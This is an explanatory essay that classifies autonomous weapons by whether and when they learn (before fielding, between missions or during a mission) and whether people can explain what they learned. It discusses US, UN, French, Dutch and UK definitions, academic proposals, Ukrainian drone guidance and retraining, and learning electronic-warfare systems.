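# Classifying autonomous weapons by how they learn and whether people can explain what they have learned

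## What it means for an autonomous weapon to learn

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Many follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, while some newer ones use software trained on data. In principle, a weapon could also keep changing its own software during use. Such changes would matter a good deal to a commander who has to foresee what the weapon will do, but the most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon does not mention learning. One way to include it is to classify these weapons by how much they change with experience and whether people can explain what the weapons have learned. This classification combines distinctions from engineering, law and military ethics, and no government has issued it as an official scale.

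### A definition without learning

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which describes a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The 2012 edition used "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the department dropped "human" but defined an operator as a person, so the meaning did not change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update to the directive, so a later edition may define the term differently.

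The definition depends on what the operator does after activation and doesn't specify how the weapon picks its target. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, likewise says that the US categories rest mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official said he expected some autonomous weapons to contain no AI.

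A landmine shows how little the wording demands. A soldier lays and arms the mine, and from then on pressure on a plate sets it off, with nobody picking the victim. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, count landmines under the US wording, along with other purely mechanical devices. One could object that a pressure plate identifies nothing, and that the department defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. The objection has some force, but it doesn't bring learning back in. A sea mine that fires only at the sound of a certain class of ship does identify its target, by a rule as fixed as the plate's. (For US policy the question is moot, because the department excludes mines from the directive. A landmine can fit the definition without falling under the policy.)

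Radar-seeking missiles, which home in on radar transmissions, are a less awkward example. If the crew picks out one radar station and fires at it, the missile is semi-autonomous in the department's terms, because it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A general type of target, such as a model of tank, doesn't count as a specific group. So a crew that sends a weapon into an area to attack whatever enemy radar it detects there has left the selection to the machine. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radars on its own from the early 1990s, and according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* it arguably met the US definition of an autonomous weapon. The V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, arguably meets it too if, as Ukrainian intelligence reports, it uses AI to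 select its targets. The definition would then put the two drones in the same class, despite thirty years of software development between them.

Lundgren and Wood think the wording is too broad because, read strictly, it covers combat dogs and even a chatbot that picks out people online and posts messages at them. They would restrict it to machine-based systems and add "if properly functioning", so that a broken weapon still counts. They would not add learning. They argue that a weapon that alters its own program in real time almost certainly could not pass the testing the law requires, so a definition that included learning would make autonomous weapons illegal by definition.

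This seems right as a point about definitions, and a UN expert group's 2026 wording for lethal systems largely follows the American one. But it leaves weapons that learn without their own class. Lundgren and Wood want a narrower label for only those weapons, because they think such weapons are worth banning in advance.

### Automation, autonomy, adaptation and learning

Much of the confusion about learning in autonomous weapons comes from treating four different things as one. An imagined drone can illustrate all four. It has a radio receiver as its only sensor and a warhead in its nose, and it attacks by diving onto a radar.

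*Automation* means that a machine carries out a task that a person would otherwise do. For example, a crew chooses a radar station to attack and enters its position, and the drone unfolds its wings, climbs, flies there and dives.

The same drone operates with *autonomy* when the crew launches it toward a stretch of coast without naming a radar. The receiver picks up several signals, the software matches one of them to a stored list of air-defence radars, and the drone heads for that radar. There is no sharp line between this and automation. Lundgren and Wood quote the International Committee of the Red Cross on this point and treat autonomy as a sliding scale. They also warn against reading the philosophical sense of the word into the engineering one. In the engineering sense, an autonomous machine carries out processes that nobody is directing at that moment, without making choices for which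 anyone could hold it responsible.

Autonomy also depends on what people allow. The Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole attack by itself, but its operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security. If Anduril and its customers dropped that step, the Altius would count as autonomous, even if its software for recognising targets did not change.

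*Adaptation* means responding differently to different inputs under fixed rules. The imagined drone corrects its heading when a crosswind pushes it sideways, and when the radar goes silent, it circles until the signal returns. Both responses were in the program at launch, though they may look clever from the ground.

*Learning* is a lasting change, driven by data or experience, in how a system turns inputs into actions. Suppose the drone's software requires a 90% match with the stored list before it attacks, and after a missed radar the software lowers that figure to 80%. The drone will now dive on a signal with an 85% match, when before the change it would have kept circling.

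Engineers can tell adaptation from learning by replaying a recording. They return the drone to the same starting condition, feed it the same signals and compare its behavior with what it did before. A drone that only adapts will do the same thing again, apart from any randomness the designers built in, while one that has learned since the recording may behave differently.

The starting condition matters because a drone that has already begun its dive will respond to a signal differently from one that is still searching, even if neither has learned anything. Engineers call this condition the system's internal state, and they call the rule for moving from one internal state to the next its transition rule. The Department of Defense glossary has similar terms. An "operating state" reflects the status of the system, and a "state transition matrix" characterises its ability to pass from one operating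 state to another. Learning changes the transition rule, whereas adaptation changes only the internal state.

Arguments go wrong when writers confuse a change in a weapon's internal state with a change in its programming, and Lundgren and Wood come close to doing so. In criticising a rival definition, they write that it would be illegal to deploy any weapon able to change its own internal states and potentially its programming. The argument about programming is serious, but the one about internal states, taken by itself, would make it illegal to deploy any missile that switches from searching to diving. They themselves list radar-seeking missiles among weapons that have existed for decades.

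The line between learning and updating internal state is not always clear. One can always treat the 90% threshold as internal state and the procedure that lowers it as part of a larger fixed rule, but then no system ever learns. The definition therefore requires a *lasting* change in how the system responds. Lowering the threshold is such a change because it affects every later signal, whereas a record that the radar on the headland has gone silent concerns only that radar and lapses when the mission ends.

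Autonomy and learning can each occur without the other. The drone with the fixed list is autonomous but does not learn. If engineers retrain a remotely piloted aircraft's image software every week, the aircraft is learning in this sense, even though a person fires every shot.

### How a trained model changes

In current practice, learning usually changes a model, which is a formula that turns an input into an output and contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Real models have thousands to billions of parameters, but a model with one is enough to show how learning works.

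Let the drone score each signal by a single multiplication, score = *w* × *x*. Here *x* is some measurement of the radar pulse and *w* is the parameter. The designers want a score near 1 for an air-defence radar and near 0 for anything else, and for the moment the drone attacks when the score reaches 1. They collect recorded signals and label each with the right answer, and these recordings are the training data. They also choose a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs get further from the right answers. A common choice is the squared error, (score − right answer)². Training means changing the parameters so as to reduce the loss, one small step at a time:

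**new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient**

The *old parameters* are the model's numbers before the step. For each parameter, the *gradient* gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Because of the minus sign, each parameter moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The designers choose the *step size*, which sets how far the parameters move. The next step starts from the *new parameters*.

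Say *w* starts at 0.5 and the training signal comes from a fishing boat's radar, with *x* = 2. The score is 1, so the drone would attack the boat. The right answer is 0, so the loss is 1. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × (score − right answer) × *x*, which is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. With a step size of 0.05, the new *w* is 0.5 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.3. The boat now scores 0.6, the loss has dropped to 0.36, and the drone would no longer attack the boat. A step size of 0.5 would have changed *w* to −1.5 and raised the loss to 9, which is why designers keep the steps small.

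The same update also lowered the score of an air-defence radar with *x* = 3 from 1.5 to 0.9, because the boat's signal and the radar's pass through the same parameter. As a result, the drone no longer attacks the kind of radar it was designed to attack. The designers didn't intend this, and the radar's signal wasn't part of the correction. Further training on both signals together brings *w* to about 0.23, where the boat scores 0.46 and the air-defence radar 0.69. The designers can then move the attack threshold between those two scores.

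Training from labelled examples, as here, is *supervised learning*. In *reinforcement learning* there are no labelled right answers. The model acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward based on the outcome. An algorithm then changes the parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. One common method uses the update step above, with a loss that falls as expected reward rises. What the model learns depends heavily on how the designers define the reward. If they reward every radar destroyed and don't penalise hitting a civilian one, training will push the model toward attacking anything that transmits.

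Anybody can work out what an update did to a system with one parameter, but when there are millions, a single update changes most of them at once. No engineer wrote the resulting rule, and reading the parameter values won't reveal it.

A weapon with a trained model may no longer be learning. Its parameters change only while a person or a program runs the update step. Once the updates stop, the drone adapts as it did with its fixed list, however much training went into the model. Engineers can stop the updates before they field the weapon, restart them between missions, or leave them running in flight.

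### What the law asks of the attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict, is a large part of why these differences matter. Three of its duties bear on weapons that learn:

- **Distinction:** attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
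- **Precautions:** attackers must take all feasible steps to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians.

Lundgren and Wood cite Articles 48 and 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions for the rules on distinction and precautions. The proportionality rule is in Article 51 of the same treaty.

These duties fall on people, who have to judge an attack before they know how it will turn out. With an autonomous weapon, that judgement rests on what they expect the weapon to do. A commander might watch tests of the imagined drone with *w* at 0.5, then send it out after an update has lowered *w* to 0.3, with the threshold still at 1. She expects it to attack air-defence radars and any fishing boats nearby, so she keeps it away from the harbour. In fact it now attacks neither, so the mission fails but no civilians are killed. If she had watched the tests at 0.3 and an update had then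 raised *w* to 0.5, the drone would have put fishing boats in danger without her knowing.

Whether she could be surprised like this depends on whether the update ran before or after the tests. Someone could have warned her only if people could tell what the update did. The classification is therefore based on when the weapon learns and whether people can understand what it learned.

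## How existing classification schemes treat learning

Most published schemes for classifying military robots rank them by how much of the work a person still does, so a weapon can learn a great deal or stop learning without changing class. Some definitions of autonomous weapons mention learning, but usually as something such weapons might or probably will do.

### Scales that measure independence

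The military ethicist Jai Galliott set out a fairly typical scale in 2015, with four levels for unmanned systems:

1. Teleoperated: an operator controls every powered movement, and the machine is no use without one.
2. Supervisory autonomy: the operator specifies movements, positions or basic actions, and the machine performs them under close watch.
3. Task autonomy: the operator sets a general task, and the machine works out a course of action and carries it out. The operator can usually look in but doesn't have to.
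4. Full autonomy: the machine creates its own tasks as well as completing them. The only human input is the decision to build it.

Learning is not part of the definition of any of these levels. Suppose two armed patrol boats guard a harbour mouth. One recognises hostile craft with software that its makers froze before delivery, and the other adjusts its software after every encounter. Both are at level 3, because the operator sets the task and the boat works out the rest. Even a level 1 vehicle can learn, if its camera software retrains on each day's footage while a soldier steers. Galliott doesn't make learning a condition of level 4 either, though a machine that invents its own tasks would arguably have to learn from experience.

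The US Air Force Research Laboratory's autonomous control levels rank aircraft in a similar way, from remotely piloted drones to full autonomy. Many of the steps between concern replanning a mission or working with other aircraft. A drone that changes its route when a new threat appears is adapting, but it may not have learned anything. US planners have also divided unmanned systems into scripted systems, which follow a plan fixed before launch; supervised systems, which rely on an operator for the harder judgements; and intelligent systems, whose software makes those judgements. Engineers could use machine learning to build an intelligent system, but they could also write its rules by hand.

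*Autonomous Weapon Systems for the Land Domain*, published on the Australian Army website The Cove, adapts the levels that the engineering body SAE International uses for automated driving. The scheme covers how tasks pass between human and machine. It deliberately does not specify "the mechanism of implementation", so it leaves out learning.

The omission makes sense if learning is a way of building a machine, which is how Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) treat it in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Their study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute drew on a dataset of 381 military systems. They adopt the defence analyst Paul Scharre's three ways of assessing autonomy: how far people are involved, how sophisticated the machine's decision-making is, and which functions it performs alone. They discuss machine learning later, when they explain how engineers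 produce the software. Programmers can write the rules themselves or build a system that derives rules from data.

A weapon's sophistication doesn't determine whether it learns. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the Meteor, an air-to-air missile whose control system finds the quickest and most energy-efficient route to its target. Systems of this type can use rules that never change to handle situations their designers didn't foresee. A much cruder weapon could learn if it had a single adjustable threshold and a procedure for changing it.

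Levels of autonomy have a poor reputation. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* points out that different writers' levels rarely agree. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that defining levels was a waste of time and money. The board objected that people supervise every autonomous system to some degree, and that talk of levels distracts from this. Caton, in a paper for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, wants policy to treat autonomy as a function that varies instead of a fixed property of a system. Boulanin and Verbruggen also prefer to look at one function at a time.

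Grading each function separately would work well for learning too, because a single grade for a whole drone would hide important differences. A drone whose navigation software keeps learning while its target recognition stays fixed is much less worrying than a drone set up the other way round.

### Caron's three classes

Caron (2020), in *Defining semi-autonomous, automated and autonomous weapon systems*, sorts weapons by who or what decides to fire. The US Predator and Reaper drones are semi-autonomous, because they can fly to a location by themselves but a person has to fire their missiles. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, is automated, because it fires at certain targets under rules that people programmed. Caron also classes the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, as automated, but its manufacturer said in 2010 that it could not fire automatically, which contradicts earlier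 reports. If the manufacturer was right, the gun is semi-autonomous. Caron says that an autonomous weapon would have to exercise moral judgement about when and whom to kill, and that no such weapon exists.

This standard is much higher than the American one. The Department of Defense classifies a weapon that chooses and fires at targets under programmed rules as autonomous, while Caron classifies it as only automated.

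In his article, Caron mentions learning only when he discusses AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol after playing many games against itself. He offers it as an example of progress in AI and doesn't use learning to separate his classes. He also denies that better programming would produce autonomy. If engineers worked out how people make moral decisions and programmed those patterns into a robot, he would still call the robot pre-programmed.

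A weapon that keeps learning in service doesn't clearly fit any of Caron's classes. It exercises no moral judgement, so it isn't autonomous in his sense, but it may be firing under a rule that nobody programmed. The automated class is probably the best fit, since people at least wrote the learning procedure. But putting it there creates a problem for one of Caron's main conclusions, that criminal responsibility is easier to assign for an automated weapon's mistakes than for an autonomous one's because particular people determined how the automated weapon ought to react. That is plausible for Iron Dome as he describes it. If a weapon has revised its own reactions since delivery, however, those people determined how it would learn, and possibly not much else. Learning therefore matters for assigning criminal responsibility, even though Caron's classes ignore it.

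### Definitions that require more than target selection

*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares twelve definitions from states and international organisations. Only the French and Chinese ones stress learning. China lists "evolution" through autonomous learning among five basic characteristics. France wrote in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons "would most likely possess self-learning capabilities". It reasoned that programmers can't anticipate every situation in a military operation, and added that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. France described learning as very likely rather than required, so a weapon that didn't learn could still meet its description if it operated with no human supervision at all.

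The Dutch definition of 2017 covers weapons that select and engage targets "matching certain predefined criteria". Read strictly, it excludes a weapon that revises its own criteria, whereas France expected its future weapons to select targets independently of the criteria that programmers had set. Dutch and French diplomats could therefore use the term "autonomous weapons" for almost opposite kinds of machine.

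NATO's glossary is harder to place because it does not make clear whether autonomy involves learning. It contrasts automated systems, which follow predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, with autonomous ones, which act on "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness". Acquired knowledge might mean new rules for recognising a tank, or only a map that the machine filled in during the flight.

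The United Kingdom set a different test. Its Ministry of Defence wrote in 2017 that an autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The ministry had used this language since at least 2011, and Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* took it to imply a level of self-awareness close to general AI. This test was so strict that the ministry could say it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The ministry replaced the document in 2022. According to Lundgren and Wood, the new definition is less strict but still narrower than the American one.

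The British test was strict, but it did not depend on learning. The imagined drone that lowers its match threshold after missing a radar has learned something, but it does not understand what its commander is trying to achieve. A machine that did understand this could have learned to do so in training, before engineers froze it.

According to the Wikipedia article *Lethal autonomous weapon*, Heather Roff, a researcher on military autonomy, describes these weapons as "capable of learning and adapting" how they function when circumstances change. As a definition, this would make learning a requirement. But Lundgren and Wood quote a 2013 chapter in which she says that machine autonomy is merely the ability to act without anyone immediately directing the action, so the phrase may not reflect her view accurately.

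Roff's own data also suggest that the requirement would exclude most of the weapons people argue about. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) describes Roff's database of 284 weapon systems deployed by the five largest arms exporters. Roff coded each system for about 20 capabilities and grouped these into three indices: self-mobility, self-direction (which relates to identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). Most "smart" weapons scored well on mobility and direction, but few if any had self-determination. None of the indices measures learning as such. When Roff said that systems would need to learn and update their plans while deployed, she was describing where the technology was heading.

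### Changing state and changing the rules

Taddeo and Blanchard think definitions of autonomous weapons should mention learning, because it affects how predictable a weapon is and who is responsible for what it does. They criticise even the American and Red Cross definitions, which they consider the most comprehensive, for leaving learning out.

They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that people deploy to exert physical force and that can "identify, select or attack" a target without another agent intervening. It must at least be able to change its own internal states to pursue a goal, and it "may also be endowed with some abilities for changing its own transition rules".

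The difference is easier to see in symbols:

**next state = *F*(current state, input)**

Here *F* is the transition rule. A loitering weapon is a munition that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. A simple one might, for example, have two states, searching and attacking, and *F* would move it from searching to attacking whenever its camera shows a missile launcher. When a launcher drives into view, the weapon's state changes to attacking and it dives, but *F* stays the same.

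Now suppose the weapon's software detects that launchers often have fuel trucks parked beside them, and starts to treat a lone fuel truck as a target, even though the truck might belong to a local farmer rather than the enemy's army. This time *F* has changed, since a picture of a lone fuel truck that would have left the weapon circling yesterday makes it dive today.

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, whom Boulanin and Verbruggen quote, says that a machine learns when it changes in a way that improves its expected future performance. This definition works well enough for a chess program, but people may disagree about what counts as good performance for a weapon. A change that makes a weapon attack more farmers still alters what its commander can expect. It is therefore safer to count any lasting change in the rule a weapon follows as learning, whether or not it improves performance.

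Taddeo and Blanchard take the distinction between autonomy and adaptability from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders. Floridi and Sanders call an agent autonomous if it can change state without directly responding to something outside it. They call it adaptable if its interactions can change its transition rules, so "adaptability" here, confusingly, means learning.

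Taddeo and Blanchard say that an agent's internal state is its configuration at a given moment, and their example includes the weights of a neural network, which are the parameters that training adjusts. If weights belong to the internal state, then a weapon that retrains itself in flight is only changing state, even though it will respond differently to every later picture. The distinction works better if the weights belong to *F* and "state" covers only temporary conditions, such as whether the weapon is searching or attacking. With that change, it separates learning weapons from the rest quite well, though it doesn't cover whether anybody can understand what the weapon has learned.

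### The neutrality objection

Lundgren and Wood call this definition "demanding" and reject it. Some of their complaints have little to do with learning. For example, they point out that "kinetic force" leaves out jamming and cyberattacks. The complaint about learning goes roughly as follows:

1. A basic definition of autonomous weapons should not prejudge whether they are acceptable, at least if a reasonable alternative definition is available.
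2. States have to test weapons before fielding them, and a weapon that keeps learning in service almost certainly can't undergo the necessary tests.
3. If in-service learning is part of the definition, every autonomous weapon is a weapon that keeps learning in service.
4. Therefore no state could lawfully field any autonomous weapon, and the definition has settled the argument before anyone has made it.

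Many good definitions pick out forbidden things, which could be raised as an objection to premise 1. For example, an international treaty defines blinding laser weapons and bans them. Lundgren and Wood can accept this, since they are happy to define learning weapons as a separate class in order to ban them. They worry about the general term. If "autonomous weapon" means a weapon that learns, an argument against learning weapons will also sound like an argument against older weapons such as the Harpy. That seems like a real danger in a debate where people already misunderstand one another.

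The argument fails against Taddeo and Blanchard even if premise 2, a claim about law and testing, is true, so that premise can be accepted for now.

The problem is premise 3, because Taddeo and Blanchard write that a weapon *may* be able to change its transition rules, not that it must. They also explicitly say that both rule-based and learning systems qualify as autonomous. A drone with a fixed list of enemy radars meets their definition without learning anything. Lundgren and Wood seem to have noticed the "may", because they write that the definition makes changing internal states "and potentially also programming" essential. But changing its programming isn't essential if a weapon can meet the definition without doing so. The objection then rests only on changing internal states, which even simple missiles do.

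They make a stronger point in a footnote, where they argue that Taddeo and Blanchard's later papers used this definition to support criticisms of autonomous weapons that apply only if the weapons learn continuously in service. If they are right, the later papers assumed that the weapons do learn this way, when the definition says only that they may. That would be a serious mistake, but correcting it would mean changing the later papers, not the definition.

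Taddeo and Blanchard's definition includes learning only as something an autonomous weapon "may" do, so it doesn't provide the clear threshold they wanted, below which a system has no ability to learn. Without the clause, the definition would cover exactly the same weapons. The clause is useful as a reminder that some autonomous weapons might learn, but it can't be used to distinguish them from the ones that don't.

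So the neutrality objection works best against a definition that truly requires learning, such as Roff's wording if one reads it strictly.

### Building definitions from modules

Lundgren and Wood start from a base definition close to the American one and add terms to suit each purpose, rather than replacing one fixed definition with another. A regulator worried about sentry guns could add that the weapon targets people, while a navy writing rules for mine-hunting boats could leave that out and specify which tasks the boats do alone.

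One proposed scheme has ten groups of terms. The first covers autonomy, state transitions and self-learning. Another covers which steps of an attack the machine carries out by itself, from finding a target to assessing the damage. The rest cover topics such as lethality, whether the targets are people or objects, swarming, and electronic or cyber warfare.

This framework only partly accounts for learning. Lundgren and Wood say that one of the most important things to specify is which internal states a system can change on its own and whether it can modify its own programming. Yet their sample definition for this group has only one blank to fill in, "with autonomy of level *n*". As with Galliott's scale, a reader who sees "level 3" can't tell whether the weapon learns. A separate blank for learning would fix this.

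None of the ten groups covers explainability. Lundgren and Wood mention in passing that the standard definition includes weapons whose workings are "transparent or opaque", but they don't offer a term for this distinction. They say their list is incomplete, so others could add one. A refined definition might then cover only weapons that select and engage targets without human input, keep learning in service, and learn things their operators can't explain.

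A term for explainability would be harder to write than most of the others because it would have to specify who needs the explanation and what for. Whether a weapon can swarm doesn't depend on who is asking, but an engineer may be able to explain an update that makes no sense to the officer who has to use the weapon. Lundgren and Wood cite research to the effect that explanations of AI systems depend on the audience and the task, though they use it to make a point about definitions.

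In 2019 the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons listed potential characteristics of the technology, and Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce the list. It includes both "self-adaption" and explainability, along with predictability, reliability and the ability of people to intervene. The group did not grade weapons on any of these or say how they might combine. There doesn't seem to be a published scale that sorts military robots into those that don't learn, those that learn in ways people can explain and those that learn in ways people can't.

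## Learning before fielding, between missions and during a mission

An autonomous weapon can learn before an armed force fields it, between missions, or during a mission. The timing determines whether people have a chance to catch a mistake before the weapon acts on it. Engineers who retrain a drone between missions can examine the result before the next launch, but if the drone retrains itself on the way to a target, nobody sees the new version until it has acted.

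The three stages differ in where the data come from, what changes, who approves the change and how people can reverse it. Governments and companies have published a fair amount about the data, but very little about approval or reversal.

### Frozen systems

A frozen system does all its learning during development, and its learned parameters stay the same once it is in the field. The guidance modules on cheap attack drones in Ukraine are a well-documented example. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), describes one made by a company called The Fourth Law. The module consists of a camera and a small computer board and costs about $50 to $100. The pilot flies the drone until a target such as a truck comes into view, then flips a switch. One algorithm tracks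 the truck, another flies the drone, and a neural network (a type of trained model) keeps redrawing the truck's outline as it moves. If jamming cuts the radio link during the final approach, the drone carries on without the pilot.

According to CSIS, guidance of this kind raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The study drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a product to sell, so the true gain may be smaller. CSIS also discusses drones that learn from each operation, but says AI on frontline drones does only basic recognition and tracking for now. A drone that blows itself up can pass on what it learned only if it transmits the lesson first.

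Developers supply the data for a frozen system. The Ukrainian company ZIR, for example, used open-source data to train a model that identifies tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. After delivery only the drone's internal state changes, for instance from searching to locked on. The armed forces approve the model once, when they accept it into service. There is no later change to reverse, so if the model is bad, they have to withdraw the drone or replace its software.

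A drone isn't an autonomous weapon when the pilot picks its target. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, called the current state of the technology "task-level autonomy". Some drones now seem to go further. In August 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* listed two common uses for models trained on its battlefield data. In one, the operator picks the target. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic lets the drone attack without human approval, it is an autonomous weapon, even if its parameters are frozen.

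### When the battlefield changes

Freezing a model keeps its rule the same, but the model may still do badly in the field if the mix of inputs there differs from the mix it learned from. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, give the civilian example of software that recognises objects in pictures, which can fail when the lighting, viewpoint or background is new.

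The imagined radar-hunting drone shows how this happens. After training on both signals, its one parameter *w* is about 0.23, so a fishing boat's radar (*x* = 2) scores 0.46 and an air-defence radar (*x* = 3) scores 0.69. Suppose the designers set the attack threshold at 0.6 and freeze the model. A year later, the fishing fleet buys new radar sets with *x* = 2.8. These score 0.64, so the drone attacks the boats. The enemy has also modified its air-defence radars to *x* = 2.4. These score 0.55, so the drone ignores them.

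The overall error rate depends on how common the new signals are:

**overall error = (share of old signals × error on old signals) + (share of new signals × error on new signals)**

Suppose the drone misclassifies 2% of the old signals and 40% of the new ones. If new signals make up 5% of those it receives, the overall error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40%, or 3.9%. If they make up half, the overall error is 21%. Engineers who tested the drone again on the original recordings would still measure 2%.

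In Ukraine such shifts are often deliberate. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their recognition models because the decoys and camouflage keep changing. The problem also affects parts of a drone that aren't trained, such as its radio. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming crippled it in Ukraine.

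Freezing a weapon's model removes the risk that it will change without anyone checking it, but leaves the risk that it will become less accurate as conditions change. Which risk is worse depends on the task. A model that recognises a warship by its engine noise might stay accurate for years, while one that distinguishes tanks from inflatable decoys may become unreliable within months.

### Retraining between missions

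Between-mission retraining means updating a fielded system with new data while it is out of use, then releasing the new version. Each version stays unchanged during a mission.

Ukraine has built a large system for training models on battlefield data. Its Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million labelled frames, mostly from the military's DELTA combat system, and the defence ministry keeps adding more. A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, offers visual and thermal images of aerial targets, mainly for developers building drones that intercept other drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reported in June 2026 that the companies were using it both to train new models and to fine-tune existing ones. Foreign developers are also gaining access. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) covered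 the first announcement in March, and the UK government (2026) announced British access to Avengers in August.

The developers send their training code to a secure platform and can't copy the footage, an official told UNITED24 Media. This protects the data from theft but doesn't guarantee that the resulting model will work well.

The ministry says that a system trained on Avengers data detects 70% of enemy targets in drone video and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. It gives no figure for false alarms, which matter at least as much if a similar model will choose what to attack.

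CSIS gives a timetable for this kind of retraining at Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model. It then updates the software on all the stations remotely. Although Zvook is a sensor network rather than a weapon, the same steps would work for a drone's target recognition. Ukrainian companies also favour small models, which are trained on small datasets, run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain.

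The ministry checks whether companies applying to Avengers have ties to Russia or are under sanctions, but its announcement leaves out who approves a retrained model. Undoing an update should be easy in principle, because engineers can keep the old parameters and reload them. But somebody has to know which drones carry which version, and the old version will still misidentify any decoy that prompted the update.

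In Russia, too, companies that sell to both civilian and military customers continuously retrain their models on data from civilian and security work, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. A military drone could therefore inherit changes that engineers made for a civilian customer.

The US Air Force has an older process that resembles retraining. Its aircraft carry mission data files, which help their electronic warfare equipment identify and respond to enemy signals. Specialists rewrite these files when the signals change. Air Combat Command's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a faster version, built around a risk assessment matrix. People edit the files, so no model is learning, but a retrained model could go through a similar check before release.

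In 2023 the commander of the Air Force's Spectrum Warfare Wing wanted to send out AI-enabled updates within three hours of pilots detecting a new threat (Breaking Defense, *180 minutes to kill*, 2023). His successor told DefenseScoop (2024) that he wanted fixes to arrive in less than three hours, and by 2025 the wing had sped up its testing and deployment (Breaking Defense, *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development*, 2025). If a retrained model had to meet the same deadline, there would be little time to find out what else the update had changed.

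### The X-62A

Engineers have revised AI software between real flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. In December 2022, developers loaded AI agents, programs that can fly the aircraft, and flew it over several days, collecting live-flight data, according to DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's advanced research agency. By September 2023, the aircraft had completed 21 test flights, and engineers had reprogrammed the agents almost daily, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

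Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports a total of over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Lines of software usually change because somebody rewrote them, whereas retraining changes a model's parameters. Kohler doesn't separate the two, so the figure could include a lot of retraining or hardly any.

Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI at any time, and Kohler says they never needed to during the dogfights. Their ability to do so protected the aircraft from a bad update, but the update would have remained until engineers removed it on the ground. A small attack drone has no safety pilot, so engineers have to find a bad update before takeoff.

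The X-62A isn't an autonomous weapon, since its combat was simulated. The Air Force hopes to work similarly with its planned robot wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside piloted fighters. An official quoted in Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* said the aim is to fly, criticise the software, send in fixes and return the next day with a better version.

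### Learning during a mission

In-service learning continues while the weapon operates. Most of the public evidence comes from electronic warfare, where aircraft jam or deceive enemy radios and radars. Some definitions of a weapon may exclude jammers, but learning in flight would be especially useful for them. DARPA explains that current aircraft identify a radar and then apply a preprogrammed countermeasure, which works less well against digital radars that can change their signals.

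Lockheed Martin flight-tested a learning jammer for DARPA's BLADE program. Engineers flew it for several hours in a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft, at a government test site (Lockheed Martin, 2016). The system sensed, characterised and jammed test signals that included military radios, cell phones and specialised data links. The company says the jammer learned to counter changing signals and that the approach takes "minutes, not months", but it doesn't say whether the system kept anything it learned after the flight. If it didn't, this may have been a sophisticated form of adaptation.

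DARPA also funded a similar program against radars, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures. BAE Systems, one of the contractors, had demonstrated its version only in a closed-loop test environment when it won its next contract, according to I-Connect007's *BAE Systems Extends Cognitive Electronic Warfare Development for DARPA*. Another contractor, Leidos, later received work to bring such software to the F/A-18 fighter. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Leidos to develop electronic warfare (EW) adaptive radar countermeasures software* reports a demonstration with real electronic warfare hardware, but in a test setup rather than in combat.

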